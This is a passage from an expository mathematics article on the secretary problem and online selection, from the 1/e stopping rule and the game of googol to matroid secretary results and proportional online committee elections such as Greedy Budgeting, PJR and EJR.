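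Hiring now succeeds with probability i/m, so it is better than waiting when the sum in brackets is below 1. For 100 candidates, the sum first falls below 1 at position 38. Under the best rule, the employer therefore rejects the first 37 and succeeds with probability 0.371.

This calculation requires the employer to know m, the number of applicants. If the employer doesn't know it, every rejection carries the risk that nobody else will come. Freeman reports that if the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to some large N, it is best to observe only about N/e² applicants, or 13.5% of N, before being willing to hire, and the chance of success is about 0.27. If the number follows a less favourable distribution, even the best rule's chance of success can be arbitrarily close to zero.

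### From the fiancé problem to the game of googol

The problem circulated by word of mouth for a decade before it appeared in print. Ferguson gathered the recollections of those involved. Merrill Flood remembered presenting it as the "fiancé problem" at a conference on logistics in January 1950. Herbert Robbins recalled discussing it at Columbia University in 1953–54, and Frederick Mosteller learned of it in 1955 from Andrew Gleason, who said he had heard it from someone else.

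Martin Gardner published the secretary problem in his *Scientific American* column in February 1960 and credited it to John Fox and Gerald Marnie. The March issue outlined a solution by Leo Moser and J. R. Pounder. Lindley published the first solution in a scientific journal in 1961, and Dynkin's paper followed in 1963. Sources still differ on whom to credit. *Heuristic Solutions for the Best Secretary Problem* (2025) attributes the exact rule to a 1966 paper by John Gilbert and Mosteller, while Bradac and colleagues call the 1/e rule Dynkin's.

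Ferguson also looked for earlier examples. In 1875 the mathematician Arthur Cayley asked how to play a lottery in which a player may draw several tickets, one after another, but receives only the value of the last one. With tickets worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds and at most two draws, the best strategy yields 38/12 pounds on average. Cayley's player knows all the values in advance and tries to maximize the average payout rather than the chance of getting the top ticket. Ferguson excludes the lottery because he reserves the name "secretary problem" for problems in which the payoff depends only on ranks.

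After his first wife died in 1611, the astronomer Johannes Kepler considered eleven women over about two years and married the fifth. The optimal rule for eleven candidates is to reject the first four, so the fifth is the earliest possible choice. But Kepler was not following this rule, because he had first gone back to the fourth woman, who turned him down.

In Gardner's version, an adversary writes a different positive number on each of several slips of paper and shuffles them. The numbers can be as small as a fraction or as large as a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) or larger. A player turns the slips over one at a time and tries to stop at the largest number. Unlike the employer in the proof of optimality, the player sees the numbers themselves. Samuels (1993), in *Secretary Problems as a Source of Benchmark Bounds*, notes that the published solution simply assumed that only the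 numbers' ranks matter.

With two slips, this assumption is false. A player who uses only ranks wins with probability 1/2, since there is nothing to compare the first number with. The player can instead pick a number x in advance, keep the first slip if its number is above x, and otherwise take the second. This wins for certain if x lies between the two numbers and with probability 1/2 if not, so if x lies between them with probability c, the player wins with probability (1 + c)/2. Knowing how the numbers arise can help with many slips too. If they are independent draws from a known continuous distribution, the player can win with probability at least 0.58, however many slips there are.

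To solve the game, one therefore has to show that the person writing the slips can make the numbers useless. Ferguson's answer to the question of who had done this was "Nobody", though he credited Stephen Samuels with the more difficult half, a 1981 proof about uniformly distributed numbers. Ferguson then gave a solution himself. The writer first draws a hidden ceiling θ above 1, with density $\alpha/\theta^{\alpha+1}$ for some small α > 0, and then draws all m numbers uniformly between 0 and θ. If the largest of the first i numbers is above 1, it is the largest of all with probability

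$$\frac{\alpha+i}{\alpha+m},$$

whatever the numbers are. A high number might be close to the ceiling, but it is also evidence that the ceiling is high, and the two effects cancel out. As α shrinks, the probability approaches i/m, exactly what the player would know from ranks alone. The writer can thus hold the player's advantage from seeing the numbers below any given amount. According to Samuels, Silverman and Nádas showed in 1991 that with three slips the writer can eliminate this advantage completely.

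### The best candidate or a high score

The 1/e rule also guarantees 1/e of the best score in expectation, but only if no score is negative. If the best candidate is worth 1 point and a bad one is worth −100, a rule can pick the best candidate 37% of the time and still have a negative expected value.

The expected score is often much higher than this guarantee. Suppose six candidates are worth 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points, and the employer must hire the last one if nobody has been hired earlier. If the employer observes two candidates before choosing, the probability of hiring the best is 0.428, but the average score is 4.67 points, 78% of the maximum. Observing only one gives the same average, although it reduces the chance of hiring the best to 0.381.

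Lindley called that aim "nothing but the best" and also studied how to make the average rank of the person hired as good as possible. For the second aim, the optimal rule becomes less demanding over time. It first accepts only a candidate who is the best so far, later also the second-best so far, and so on. Freeman reports that Chow, Moriguti, Robbins and Samuels showed in 1964 that this rule keeps the average rank below 3.87, however many candidates there are.

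However, 1/e remains the limit for a guarantee that holds for all non-negative scores. Babaioff and colleagues note that this does not follow easily from the limit on the chance of hiring the best candidate. A rule that misses the best candidate may still hire someone almost as good. If the adversary prevents this by making the best candidate stand out, her score may reveal that she is the best. The adversary can avoid both problems by drawing Ferguson's numbers X, as in the game of googol, and giving each candidate the score $B^X$ for some huge B. The scores contain no more information than the numbers did, but the runner-up's score is now almost always a negligible fraction of the best score. The rule's expected fraction of the best score is then hardly more than its chance of hiring the best candidate, which for large m is at most slightly above 1/e.

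### A model of arrival

The game of googol already used the random-arrival model, because an adversary chooses the numbers and shuffling sets their order. In the 2000s, computer scientists began to use this combination as a general model of how inputs arrive. Babaioff and colleagues illustrate it with the sale of a car to buyers who come one at a time, each with a single bid. They chose random arrival because they found an adversarial order needlessly pessimistic, while a known distribution of bids assumes too much knowledge of the buyers.

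This changed what researchers wanted to prove. The statisticians had mostly looked for the exact optimal rule under particular assumptions about payoffs and information. The computer scientists wanted a rule that guaranteed a fraction of the best offline value for any scores, even if the rule was not optimal. They also applied the approach to more complicated choices. In Babaioff and colleagues' framework, the seller knows in advance which combinations of bids she can accept together, and the goal is usually a high total value. If she can accept only one bid, this is the original problem, and if she can accept up to k bids, it corresponds to choosing a committee with k seats. Other examples are travellers competing for seats on connecting flights and advertisers wanting different shares of the same space.

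Bidders in an auction may also react to the rule by misstating their bids or when they are present. Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and Parkes (2004) study such buyers in *Adaptive Limited-Supply Online Auctions*. Their auction has a learning phase followed by an accepting phase, like the 1/e rule, but has a special provision for buyers who are present during both, because such a buyer's bid could otherwise raise the price she later pays. For a single item and bids drawn independently from an unknown distribution, the auction gives buyers no reason to lie and still achieves a competitive ratio of 1/e for the value of the sale. The ratio for the seller's revenue is 1/4, measured against an offline auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

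## Choosing several candidates by a single score

A board with k seats can also add up the voters' scores for each candidate and look for the k hires with the highest sum. With approval ballots, a candidate's number is her count of approvals. Adding these counts over a committee W gives the same total as counting, for each voter, how many members she approves:

$$\sum_{c \in W} |\{i : i \text{ approves } c\}| \;=\; \sum_{i} |\{c \in W : i \text{ approves } c\}|.$$

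The committee with the highest sum therefore gives the voters the greatest total satisfaction. An offline rule can elect this committee by choosing the k candidates with the most approvals, which is approval voting for a committee. In an earlier example, this rule elected x, y and z and left the first voter without a representative. The sum doesn't depend on who gave the approvals, so the guarantees below hold for any number of voters but don't ensure that each group gets its share. The sum also doesn't cover submodular scores, where a candidate adds less the more members the committee already has.

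Extra seats help little when an adversary chooses the order. With the rising scores described earlier, almost the whole total comes from the last candidate of the rise, and a rule with k seats has only k chances to pick that candidate. With m candidates, it can secure about k/m of the best total, or a tenth with 100 seats and 1,000 candidates. In random order, the fraction approaches 1 as the number of seats grows.

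### One bar for all later candidates

If the board knew the score of the k-th best candidate, it could hire everyone who reaches it. Gupta and Singla analyse a rule that estimates this score by observing and rejecting the first δm candidates, where δ is a small fraction. About δk of the k best candidates should be among them, so the δk-th best observed score is a natural estimate. To be safe, the rule sets the bar slightly higher, at the (1 − ε)δk-th best observed score, and then hires the first k candidates above it.

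Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and 100 seats, and δ and ε are both 0.2. The rule observes the first 200 candidates without hiring any. On average, 20 of the top 100 are among them, and the rule sets the bar at the 16th best score observed. In roughly seven cases out of eight, only members of the top 100 meet this bar. About 80 of the 1,000 candidates meet it, but 16 of them were in the first 200, so the rule hires about 64. If the top 100 all have nearly the same score, the total score of those hired is about 64% of the best possible.

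A longer observation phase gives a more accurate bar but wastes more good candidates. The rule loses a fraction δ of the best total by observing and a fraction of order ε through the safety margin. The chance of a badly wrong bar is at most about $e^{-\varepsilon^2\delta k}$, which is small enough if ε²δk is of order log k. Setting δ = ε then makes δ³ of order (log k)/k, so the total loss is at most of order

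$$\frac{\log k}{k^{1/3}}.$$

This rule needs a random order only to make the observed candidates a fair sample. If the threshold is right, the rule selects everyone above it, whatever order they arrive in. Such a rule is called order-oblivious, meaning that it selects nobody from an initial random sample and its guarantee holds even if an adversary arranges all later arrivals. Old data can also supply the sample. Gupta and Singla show that if each candidate's score is an independent random draw, one earlier draw for each candidate can replace the observation phase, and the guarantee holds in any fixed order.

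For a single seat, a random sample alone guarantees a 0.25 chance of hiring the best candidate, and shuffling the later arrivals too raises this to 0.37. To derive the first figure, suppose the 1/e rule observes a random fraction x of the candidates and an adversary orders the rest. If the second-best candidate is not in the sample, the adversary places her before the best, and the rule hires her or someone earlier. The rule therefore succeeds only if the second-best is in the sample and the best is not. With many candidates, this has probability x(1 − x), which is 0.233 at x = 1/e and at most 1/4, reached at x = 1/2.

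### A bar that moves

An order-adaptive rule relies on random order throughout. Gupta and Singla's version starts hiring early, when it knows little, and recalculates the bar each time the number of arrivals has doubled. If it first observes δm candidates, the safety margin in window j, counting from 0, is $\sqrt{\delta/2^j}$, so it shrinks as the sample grows. With 1,000 candidates, 100 seats and an observation phase of 125, this gives:

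| Arrivals | Bar | Candidates above it among all 1,000 | Expected hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | none, observation only | – | 0 |
| 126–250 | 8th best of the first 125 | about 64 | 8 |
| 251–500 | 19th best of the first 250 | about 76 | 19 |
| 501–1,000 | 41st best of the first 500 | about 82 | 41 |

The expected total is 68 hires, slightly more than the 64 with a fixed bar. The gap grows with committee size. With 10,000 seats, a fixed bar with a 10% margin, set after 10% of arrivals, fills about 81% of the seats, while doubling windows that start after 3% of arrivals fill about 91%.

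The early bars are inaccurate, but they apply to few candidates, and the bar for the second half is based on the whole first half. With δ of order √(log k / k), the rule's total loss is of the same order. However, the rule no longer protects against an adversary who arranges the later arrivals. She could send the weak candidates first to lower the bar, and the rule would then fill its seats with mediocre ones.

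Kleinberg (2005), in *A multiple-choice secretary algorithm with applications to online auctions*, removed the logarithm with a recursive rule. As Babaioff and colleagues describe it, the rule splits the arrivals into two halves and treats the first as a smaller problem with k/2 seats. In the second half, it hires everyone who scores at least as high as the (k/2)-th best candidate from the first half, until all k seats are full. With 100 seats, it fills at most 50 in the first half, at most 25 of those in the first quarter, and so on.

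The number of top-k candidates in the first half typically differs from k/2 by something of order √k, so the bar for the second half misjudges about that many candidates. The bar for the second quarter misjudges of order √(k/2), the one before it √(k/4), and so on. These numbers form a geometric series,

$$\sqrt{k}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt2} + \frac12 + \dots\right) \approx 3.4\sqrt{k}.$$

The rule therefore loses of order √k out of k hires, or a fraction of order 1/√k.

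### Why a loss of 1/√k is unavoidable

Kleinberg also proved that every rule must lose a fraction of order 1/√k of the best possible total score on some sets of candidates. Gupta and Singla sketch the reason using scores of 0, 1 and 2, and their argument works best when few candidates score 1.

Suppose there are 100 seats and a very large number of candidates, whose scores are independent draws from the same distribution. On average, 100 candidates are excellent and worth 2 points, 10 are good and worth 1 point, and the rest are worth 0. Halfway through, about 50 excellent candidates and 5 good ones have typically arrived, and the rule had to accept or reject those 5 before it was clear how many excellent ones would follow. If at least 50 follow, which happens about half the time, each good candidate accepted lowers the total by a point by taking a seat from an excellent one. If at most 40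 follow, which happens about 9% of the time, there is usually room for all the good candidates, so each one rejected lowers the total by a point.

Any rule loses, in expectation, at least a fixed fraction of a point for each good candidate in the first half. With k in place of 100 and √k in place of 10, there are about √k/2 such candidates, while the best total is about 2k, so the relative loss is of order 1/√k. If good candidates were plentiful, the rule could wait and fill its spare seats near the end. Independent draws are a special case of random arrival, so there must be at least one fixed set of candidates on which the rule does as badly as it does on average.

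The table compares the three rates, using natural logarithms and leaving out constant factors.

| Seats k | 1/√k | √(log k / k) | log k / k^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.43 |

The figures omit constants, so 0.10 for 100 seats does not mean that a rule secures 90% of the best total. The last column shows that the bound for a fixed bar is useless for committees of ordinary size, even though the rule did reasonably well with 100 seats.

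Chan, Chen and Jiang found that with two seats, a rule that only ranks candidates can guarantee at most about 0.489 of the best total, while one that sees the scores can guarantee at least 0.492. With one seat, seeing the scores gives no such advantage, as shown by work on the game of googol. *On the Strong Matroid Secretary Conjecture and Beyond* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best guarantee for rules that only rank candidates rises strictly with every additional seat.

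### The replacement rule

*A Knapsack Secretary Problem with Applications* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2007) gives a rule that guarantees 1/e of the best total for any number of seats. One version of the rule observes the first t candidates, about m/e of them, and hires none. From the start it keeps a list of the k best candidates seen so far, whether or not it hired them. When a later candidate is good enough for the list, she replaces its weakest member. The rule hires her if that member is from the observation phase, and rejects her otherwise. If t is smaller than k, imaginary candidates worth nothing fill the empty places on the list and count as observed.

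The rule never hires more than k candidates, because each hire removes an observed candidate from the list, and none of them can return. To find the chance that it hires a particular member of the best k, suppose she arrives at position i > t. She always makes the list, since fewer than k candidates are better than her. She replaces the k-th best of the first i − 1 candidates and is hired if that candidate was in the observation phase. This has probability t/(i − 1), the same as for the best of the first i − 1 candidates in the proof of the 1/e rule. Her total chance is therefore the same as the best candidate's with one seat, which is at least 1/e for the best choice of t. If the list still holds imaginary candidates when she arrives, her chance is only higher. Each of the k best candidates gets a seat with probability at least 1/e, so the expected total score is at least 1/e of the best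 possible total.

On the hiring board, the applicants' totals are 2, 1, 2, 3, 1 and 3. Suppose the rule observes c1 and c2 and ranks the later-numbered applicant higher in a tie. Then c3 pushes out c2, so the rule hires c3. Next, c4 pushes out c1, so the rule hires c4 too. Finally, c6 pushes out c3, whom the rule has already hired, so the rule rejects c6. The two hires total 5 points. Over all 720 orders, c4 and c6 each get a seat with probability 0.428, and the average total is about 3.46 points, or 58% of the maximum.

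The rule often leaves seats empty. On average, a fraction t/m of the k candidates on the list after the observation phase are among the best k overall, and no later candidate can displace them. The rule therefore fills only k(1 − t/m) seats on average, about 63% of them. A board that must fill every seat has to hire some of the last arrivals regardless of quality, which cannot lower the total score. With many seats, Kleinberg's rule is much better, because its loss disappears as k grows while this rule's guarantee stays at 1/e.

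### Limits on who may sit together

A board may also restrict the committee's composition. If it allows at most one hire from each field, it can no longer hire both c4 and c6, and the best total drops from 6 to 5, with c3 and either c4 or c6. Caps like these are an example of a matroid. Lin and Wang (2026), in *A 3.1462-Competitive Algorithm for Matroid Secretary*, define a matroid by two properties of the allowed sets, here the allowed committees:

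1. Every part of an allowed committee is itself allowed.
2. If one allowed committee has fewer members than another, the smaller one can take in some member of the larger who is not already on it and still be allowed.

Caps per category satisfy the first property. For the second, if committee J has more members than committee I, then J has more members than I in at least one category. Committee I is below the cap in that category, so it can add one of J's members from it.

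The properties also hold for nested caps, where two capped groups can share members only if one contains the other. For example, a department might hire at most eight people, including at most five applied mathematicians, of whom at most two are statisticians. The simple limit of k seats is also a matroid.

Caps that cross each other can violate the second property. Suppose the board allows at most one hire per field and at most one per level of seniority, and the candidates are a senior applied mathematician, a senior theoretician and a junior applied mathematician. The last two form an allowed committee. The first is allowed on her own, but neither of the others can join her, because the theoretician is also senior and the junior candidate is also an applied mathematician.

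When caps don't cross, an offline rule can go through the candidates from best to worst and accept everyone who still fits. This greedy method finds the best allowed committee for all non-negative scores exactly when the constraint is a matroid. In the crossing example, if the senior applied mathematician scores 3 points and the others score 2 each, the greedy method selects only her, for a total of 3 points, while the best allowed committee totals 4.

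### From a conjecture to the optimal constant

Babaioff, Immorlica and Kleinberg (2007), in *Matroids, secretary problems, and online mechanisms*, studied online selection under such constraints. They conjectured that online rules can guarantee the same constant fraction of the best total for every matroid when candidates arrive in random order. Their own rule for arbitrary matroids guarantees a fraction of order 1/log r, where r is the size of the largest allowed committee. By 2014, later work had improved this to order 1/log log r, which remained the best known guarantee for more than a decade.

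For constraints that are not matroids, there may be no constant guarantee. Suppose 10,000 candidates belong to 100 teams of 100, and the whole committee must come from one team. Each candidate is worth 1 point with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise. The best team typically has 4 or 5 good candidates. The first hire commits the board to a team whose remaining members are worth less than 1 point in total on average, so the board expects less than 2 points in total. With more candidates and teams, the best team's total grows without limit while this bound stays the same. Random arrival does not help because the values of the candidates already seen from a team are independent of the values of those still to come.

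*The Matroid Secretary Conjecture is True* (Singla, September 2026) proved the conjecture with a rule that hires each member of the best allowed committee with probability at least 1/4. The rule tosses a coin for each of the m candidates and observes as many arrivals as there are heads, about half of the total. These observed candidates form a reference pool. The rule then goes through all m candidates in a new order, with the observed ones mixed at random among the newcomers. It considers removing each observed candidate from the pool and adding each newcomer to it.

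Before making such a change, the rule compares the pool's best allowed committee with the best one after the change. It makes the change only if no candidate already processed would enter or leave that committee. It hires a newcomer if it adds her to the pool and she is in the new best committee. Everyone it has hired therefore stays in the pool's best committee, so the hires always respect the caps.

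The 1/4 comes from the chance of hiring any given member of the overall best committee. With probability 1/2, she is a newcomer rather than one of the observed candidates. Adding her to any pool puts her in its best committee and, because the constraint is a matroid, pushes out at most one other person. If she is a newcomer, the rule hires her unless it has already processed that person. If the two are equally likely to come first in the new order, the rule hires her with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

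The person a candidate would push out depends on the rule's earlier changes, which depend on the order. Singla solves this problem by making every change reversible. The rule compares the same two committees whether it is adding a candidate or removing her, so it would also allow the opposite change. For any fixed order, its changes therefore only rearrange the equally likely starting pools. This makes the pool a candidate meets independent of the order, so she has an even chance of coming before the person she would push out.

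Removing observed candidates from the pool is essential. Singla considers a variant that only adds hires, in an example with r seats and 4r candidates of nearly equal value. The variant soon reaches a point where every further hire would displace an earlier one, so it fills only on the order of √r seats.

Lin and Wang raised the guarantee to about 0.318 by protecting only hired candidates and removing others from the pool at random times. *Settling the Matroid Secretary Problem* (Huang, 2026) then raised it to 1/e for every matroid. This is optimal because filling a single seat is a special case of the matroid problem, and no algorithm can guarantee more than 1/e there.

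Huang starts from a lottery that no online rule could run. Each candidate gets a random arrival time between 0 and 1, and the lottery takes the best allowed committee among those who arrive by time p = 1/e. For each member of that committee, let σ be the time when later arrivals push her out of the best committee so far, or 1 if that never happens. The lottery keeps her with probability ln(σ/p). A member of the overall best committee arrives by time 1/e with probability 1/e. Nobody pushes her out, so σ = 1 and the lottery keeps her with probability ln e = 1. Her total chance of being selected is therefore exactly 1/e.

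The lottery uses later information to select early candidates. Huang's online rule rejects everyone before time 1/e, then accepts candidates with probabilities chosen so that, for any given set of arrivals so far, its hires have the same distribution as the lottery's survivors would if the lottery ended at that moment. Singla and Huang both developed their algorithms in long exchanges with AI models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra, and checked the proofs themselves.

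### What nested caps cost

For the department with its three nested caps, Huang's theorem means each member of the best allowed committee has at least a 37% chance of a job, so the expected total score is at least 37% of the best allowed total. The department only has to compare the candidates it has seen and check which groups of them the caps allow. It doesn't need to know how many statisticians will apply.

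Researchers had known since 2011 that a constant fraction is possible with nested caps, and Lin and Wang report that the best guarantee before September 2026 was about 0.307. The new results therefore raise the guarantee for these caps from 31% to 37%, and for matroids in general they replace a guarantee that shrinks as the committee grows. Abdi and colleagues independently proved the 1/e guarantee for a large class of matroids that includes nested caps. *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids* (Bérczi, Dughmi and colleagues, 2026) independently does the same and extends the guarantee to candidates who arrive in groups. For example, a department could interview several people each day and decide on them together. It would keep the 37% guarantee even if an adversary chose the groups, as long as the groups came in random order.

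Large caps can allow a guarantee above 37%. If each category has its own cap and there is no overall limit, the department can run Kleinberg's rule separately in each category, and the loss shrinks as the caps grow. But if a category has only one seat and its best candidate is worth more than everyone else together, the task is almost the same as the secretary problem. When each candidate counts toward two caps, such as one for field and one for seniority, Singla's method guarantees a constant fraction, but only 1/96.

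## Representation that holds in every order

Caps can stop one field from taking every seat, but the department has to define the categories in advance. JR, PJR and EJR protect groups identified from the ballots alone. With approval ballots, a simple online rule satisfies PJR in every order of arrival, so PJR does not depend on random arrival. No online rule can guarantee EJR, or even PJR if the ballots are cardinal.

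### Greedy Budgeting

Do and colleagues achieve PJR with a rule they call Greedy Budgeting. As in MES, a seat costs 1 and every voter starts with a budget of k/n.

1. When a candidate arrives, the rule adds up the money that her supporters have left.
2. If they have at least 1 in total, the rule hires her and her supporters pay 1 between them. Otherwise it rejects her.
3. If only as many candidates remain as there are empty seats, the rule hires all of them.

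The voters start with k in total, so they can't buy more than k candidates. The guarantee below holds however the supporters split the price. The natural choice is an even split, in which anyone who can't afford her share pays all she has left. The rule buys the first candidate whose supporters can afford her, whereas MES looks for the candidate who offers her supporters the most for their money.

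Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin extend Greedy Budgeting to cardinal ballots by counting everyone who gives a candidate more than zero as a supporter. On the four-member hiring board, each member starts with a budget of 1/2. The two applied mathematicians both give c1 points, so they buy c1 and have nothing left. The two theoreticians do the same with c2. Nobody can then pay for c3, c4 or c6. The board hires c1 and c2, who total 6 points across all members, while c4 and c6 would have totalled 12. On this board, Greedy Budgeting therefore works like the rule from the earlier examples that hires, for each field, the first applicant who gets any points from it.

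The rule does better on the profile with 100 voters and three seats, where 98 voters approve a and b, one approves c and one approves d. Each voter starts with 0.03, so the 98 have 2.94 together and can buy both a and b whenever they arrive. The supporters of c and d cannot pay for a seat. Step 3 gives the third seat to whichever of c and d arrives later.

### Why the order does not matter

Any ℓ-cohesive group has at least ℓ · n/k members, so they start with a combined budget of at least ℓ. Suppose the finished committee contains at most ℓ − 1 candidates approved by anyone in the group. Members pay only for candidates they approve, so they have spent at most ℓ − 1 and always had at least 1 left. Whenever a candidate whom they all approve arrived, the group could have paid for her alone, so the rule hired her. They all approve at least ℓ candidates, so the committee contains at least ℓ candidates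 they approve, which contradicts the assumption. The group therefore has the ℓ representatives that PJR requires.

The proof makes no assumption about the order. It doesn't use m either, which the rule needs only to fill leftover seats.

A similar argument covers groups that agree on much less. Suppose a group is large enough for ℓ seats but agrees on only one candidate, and the rule rejects her. The group then had less than 1 left when she arrived, so it had already spent more than ℓ − 1. Since no hire costs the group more than 1, it must already have had at least ℓ representatives. This stronger requirement is called PJR+. *Learning Proportional Committees from Violation Feedback* (Connor, 2026) defines it to mean that if a group large enough for ℓ seats unanimously approves a candidate who is not elected, its members must together approve at least ℓ elected candidates. *Maintaining Proportional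 Committees with Dynamic Candidate Sets* (Dong and Peters, 2025), which studies elections where candidates join and leave over time, credits Do and colleagues with showing that PJR+ is achievable online.

The stronger version, PJR+, matters because cohesive groups may be rare. *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (Brill and Peters, 2023) cites experiments in which large cohesive groups were uncommon and even a randomly chosen committee had a fair chance of satisfying PJR and EJR, so a rule could satisfy both without doing much for any voter. PJR+ is also easier to check. Fast algorithms can find a violation of PJR+, whereas checking PJR is coNP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

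### Two voters are enough to defeat EJR

Under EJR, one member of the group must have all ℓ representatives herself. No online rule can ensure this, even with two voters, two seats and four candidates who arrive in the order p, q, x, y:

| | p | q | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Each voter alone is a large enough group to deserve one seat. If the rule rejects p, voters might not approve any later candidate, which would leave voter 1 with no representative although she approved p. The rule must therefore hire p, and for the same reason it must hire q for voter 2. The committee is now full. Then x and y arrive, and both voters approve both candidates. The two voters are a 2-cohesive group, so one of them should have two representatives, but each has only one.

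An offline rule could choose p and x, which gives voter 1 two representatives and voter 2 one. Knowing there will be exactly four candidates doesn't help an online rule, because the last two may be candidates nobody wants.

The committee of p and q satisfies PJR, since the two voters together approve both winners. Under PJR, every hire that a group has helped to pay for counts towards its claim, however early the purchase, whereas EJR does not add together purchases by different members.

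Connor finds the same difference in another setting, where an algorithm proposes whole committees without seeing any ballots. After each failed proposal, it learns the name of one omitted candidate whom an under-represented group approves. If the goal is PJR+, the algorithm can keep every such candidate permanently and succeed after at most k failures. If the goal is EJR+, the corresponding strengthening of EJR, keeping every such candidate permanently can fill the committee while a group still has a valid complaint.

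The difficulty also arises in *temporal voting*, where voters choose one option in each of a series of rounds. *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (2025) proves that no rule satisfies EJR in this setting if the voters' preferences become known only round by round, even if the number of rounds is known from the start.

### Protecting only larger groups

Do and colleagues therefore relax EJR by protecting only larger groups. For a factor α > 1, a committee satisfies α-EJR if, in every group of at least α · ℓ · n/k voters who agree on at least ℓ candidates, some voter approves at least ℓ members of the committee. The best factor for large committees is the harmonic number

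$$H(k) = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1k,$$

which grows about as fast as the natural logarithm of k.

The rule that achieves this guarantee hires a candidate if, for some ℓ between 1 and k, at least H(k) · ℓ · n/k of her supporters have fewer than ℓ representatives so far. If seats remain empty near the end, the last arrivals fill them. The guarantee holds because if a large enough group agreed on ℓ candidates and all its members ended with fewer than ℓ representatives, they also had fewer than ℓ at every earlier point. The rule would then have hired all ℓ of their common candidates, giving everyone in the group at least ℓ representatives, which is a contradiction.

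It remains to show that the rule never needs more than k seats. Suppose again that a seat costs 1 and each voter starts with k/n. When the rule hires a candidate on behalf of a group at level ℓ, the members of that group split the price equally. The group has at least H(k) · ℓ · n/k members, so each pays at most

$$\frac{k}{n\,\ell\,H(k)}.$$

When a voter makes her r-th payment, she already has at least r − 1 representatives, namely those she has paid for. She takes part only if she has fewer than ℓ, so ℓ is at least r, and her r-th payment is at most k/(n r H(k)). Adding up all her possible payments gives at most

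$$\frac{k}{n\,H(k)}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k\right)=\frac{k}{n}.$$

No voter exceeds her budget, so the voters together buy at most k candidates.

In Do and colleagues' version of this argument, all supporters of a candidate share her price, including those who already have many representatives. Those voters might have to pay repeatedly and exceed their budgets. Dong and Peters fix this gap in the argument by charging only the under-represented group, as above.

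The table shows the guarantee for three committee sizes. The last column gives the number of representatives that at least one voter is sure to have if all voters approve the same k candidates.

| Seats k | H(k) | Share of voters needed to claim one seat under EJR | Share needed under H(k)-EJR | Representatives guaranteed if all voters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.28 | 20% | 46% | 2 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 10% | 29% | 3 |
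| 100 | 5.19 | 1% | 5.2% | 19 |

This gives minorities little protection on a board with five seats. It is more useful in a large assembly, where a group of 5.2% can count on a representative.

This rule needs at most k counts per arrival, because it only has to examine the supporters of the candidate who has just arrived. For each ℓ, it counts how many of them have fewer than ℓ representatives. Do and colleagues believed that the rule could take too long to run because finding cohesive groups is computationally hard in general, but the rule doesn't have to solve the general problem.

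They also designed a second rule to be fast. It divides the seats among several smaller committees and runs Greedy Budgeting for each, with separate money and a different minimum number of supporters. Its factor is about w(k)², where w(k) is the number that gives k when raised to its own power. For 100 seats, w(k) is 3.6 and the factor is about 13, compared with 5.19 for the first rule. Since the first rule is also fast, the second seems to have no advantage.

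### Small groups or large ones

The H(k) rule can be much worse than Greedy Budgeting for small groups, and it violates even JR. Suppose there are ten voters and ten seats, and each of the first ten candidates has a different voter as their only supporter. The H(k) rule hires nobody with fewer than three supporters, so it rejects all ten. If ten candidates with no supporters follow, they get all the seats and no voter has a representative, whereas Greedy Budgeting would have given every voter one.

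If ten unanimous favourites follow instead, as in the earlier example, the H(k) rule fills every seat with them, so each voter has ten representatives, compared with one under Greedy Budgeting.

When the first ten candidates arrive, there is no way to tell which case applies. A board that wants some of both guarantees can give each rule half the seats. A group must then be twice as large as before for Greedy Budgeting to protect it, and 2 · H(k/2) times the size required by EJR for the H(k) rule to protect it, which is 4.6 times with ten seats.

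### Waves of larger and larger groups

No online rule can improve on the factor H(k) by any fixed percentage when the committee is large. Do and colleagues prove this with waves of candidates whose groups of supporters keep growing.

An example with six voters and ten seats shows how the waves work. Suppose a rule satisfied α-EJR with α = 5/3. A group could then claim ℓ seats if it had at least 5/3 · ℓ · 6/10 = ℓ members, so each voter could claim one seat, a pair could claim two, and a trio could claim three.

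- In the first wave, each voter in turn gets a candidate whom only she approves. The rule must hire all six, since nobody may approve any later candidate.
- In the second wave, the voters form three pairs. Each pair gets up to two candidates whom both its members approve, and the adversary stops as soon as the rule hires one. The rule must hire one, because each member has only one representative so far and the pair would otherwise have a valid claim to two. This takes three more seats.
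- In the third wave, the voters form two trios. Each trio gets up to three common candidates, again until the rule hires one. Nobody has more than two representatives yet, so the rule must hire one for each trio.

This requires 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 hires for ten seats. The rule can fail even if it knows the total number of candidates in advance, because if it hires early and fewer candidates are needed, the adversary can make up the difference by adding candidates without support at the end.

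In general, the groups in wave i have α · i · n/k members, so about k/(αi) separate groups fit into the electorate, and each forces one hire. Adding up the waves gives roughly

$$\frac{k}{\alpha}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots\right)$$

hires, where the sum has about k/α terms. For large k this sum is close to H(k), so the hires exceed k if α is below H(k) by any fixed percentage. Do and colleagues send only one candidate for each group, which is enough to rule out the factor for EJR+. Plain EJR also requires the group to agree on i candidates, hence the repeated offers.

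For small committees, the waves prove less than the formula suggests:

| Seats k | Factor the rule achieves, H(k) | Factors that the waves rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.28 | up to 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.93 | up to 1.67 |
| 100 | 5.19 | up to 3.57 |

With 100 seats, for example, a factor of 100/28 allows 28 groups in the first wave, 14 in the second, 9 in the third and so on. That adds up to 101 hires, one more than the number of seats. The waves don't determine whether some rule achieves a factor of 4 with 100 seats.

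The factor grows with k because the committee cannot dismiss anyone. Dong and Peters show that a committee allowed to replace members can satisfy 2-EJR+ after every arrival with an average of only two replacements per arrival, however many seats it has.

### Three ways to relax EJR for scores

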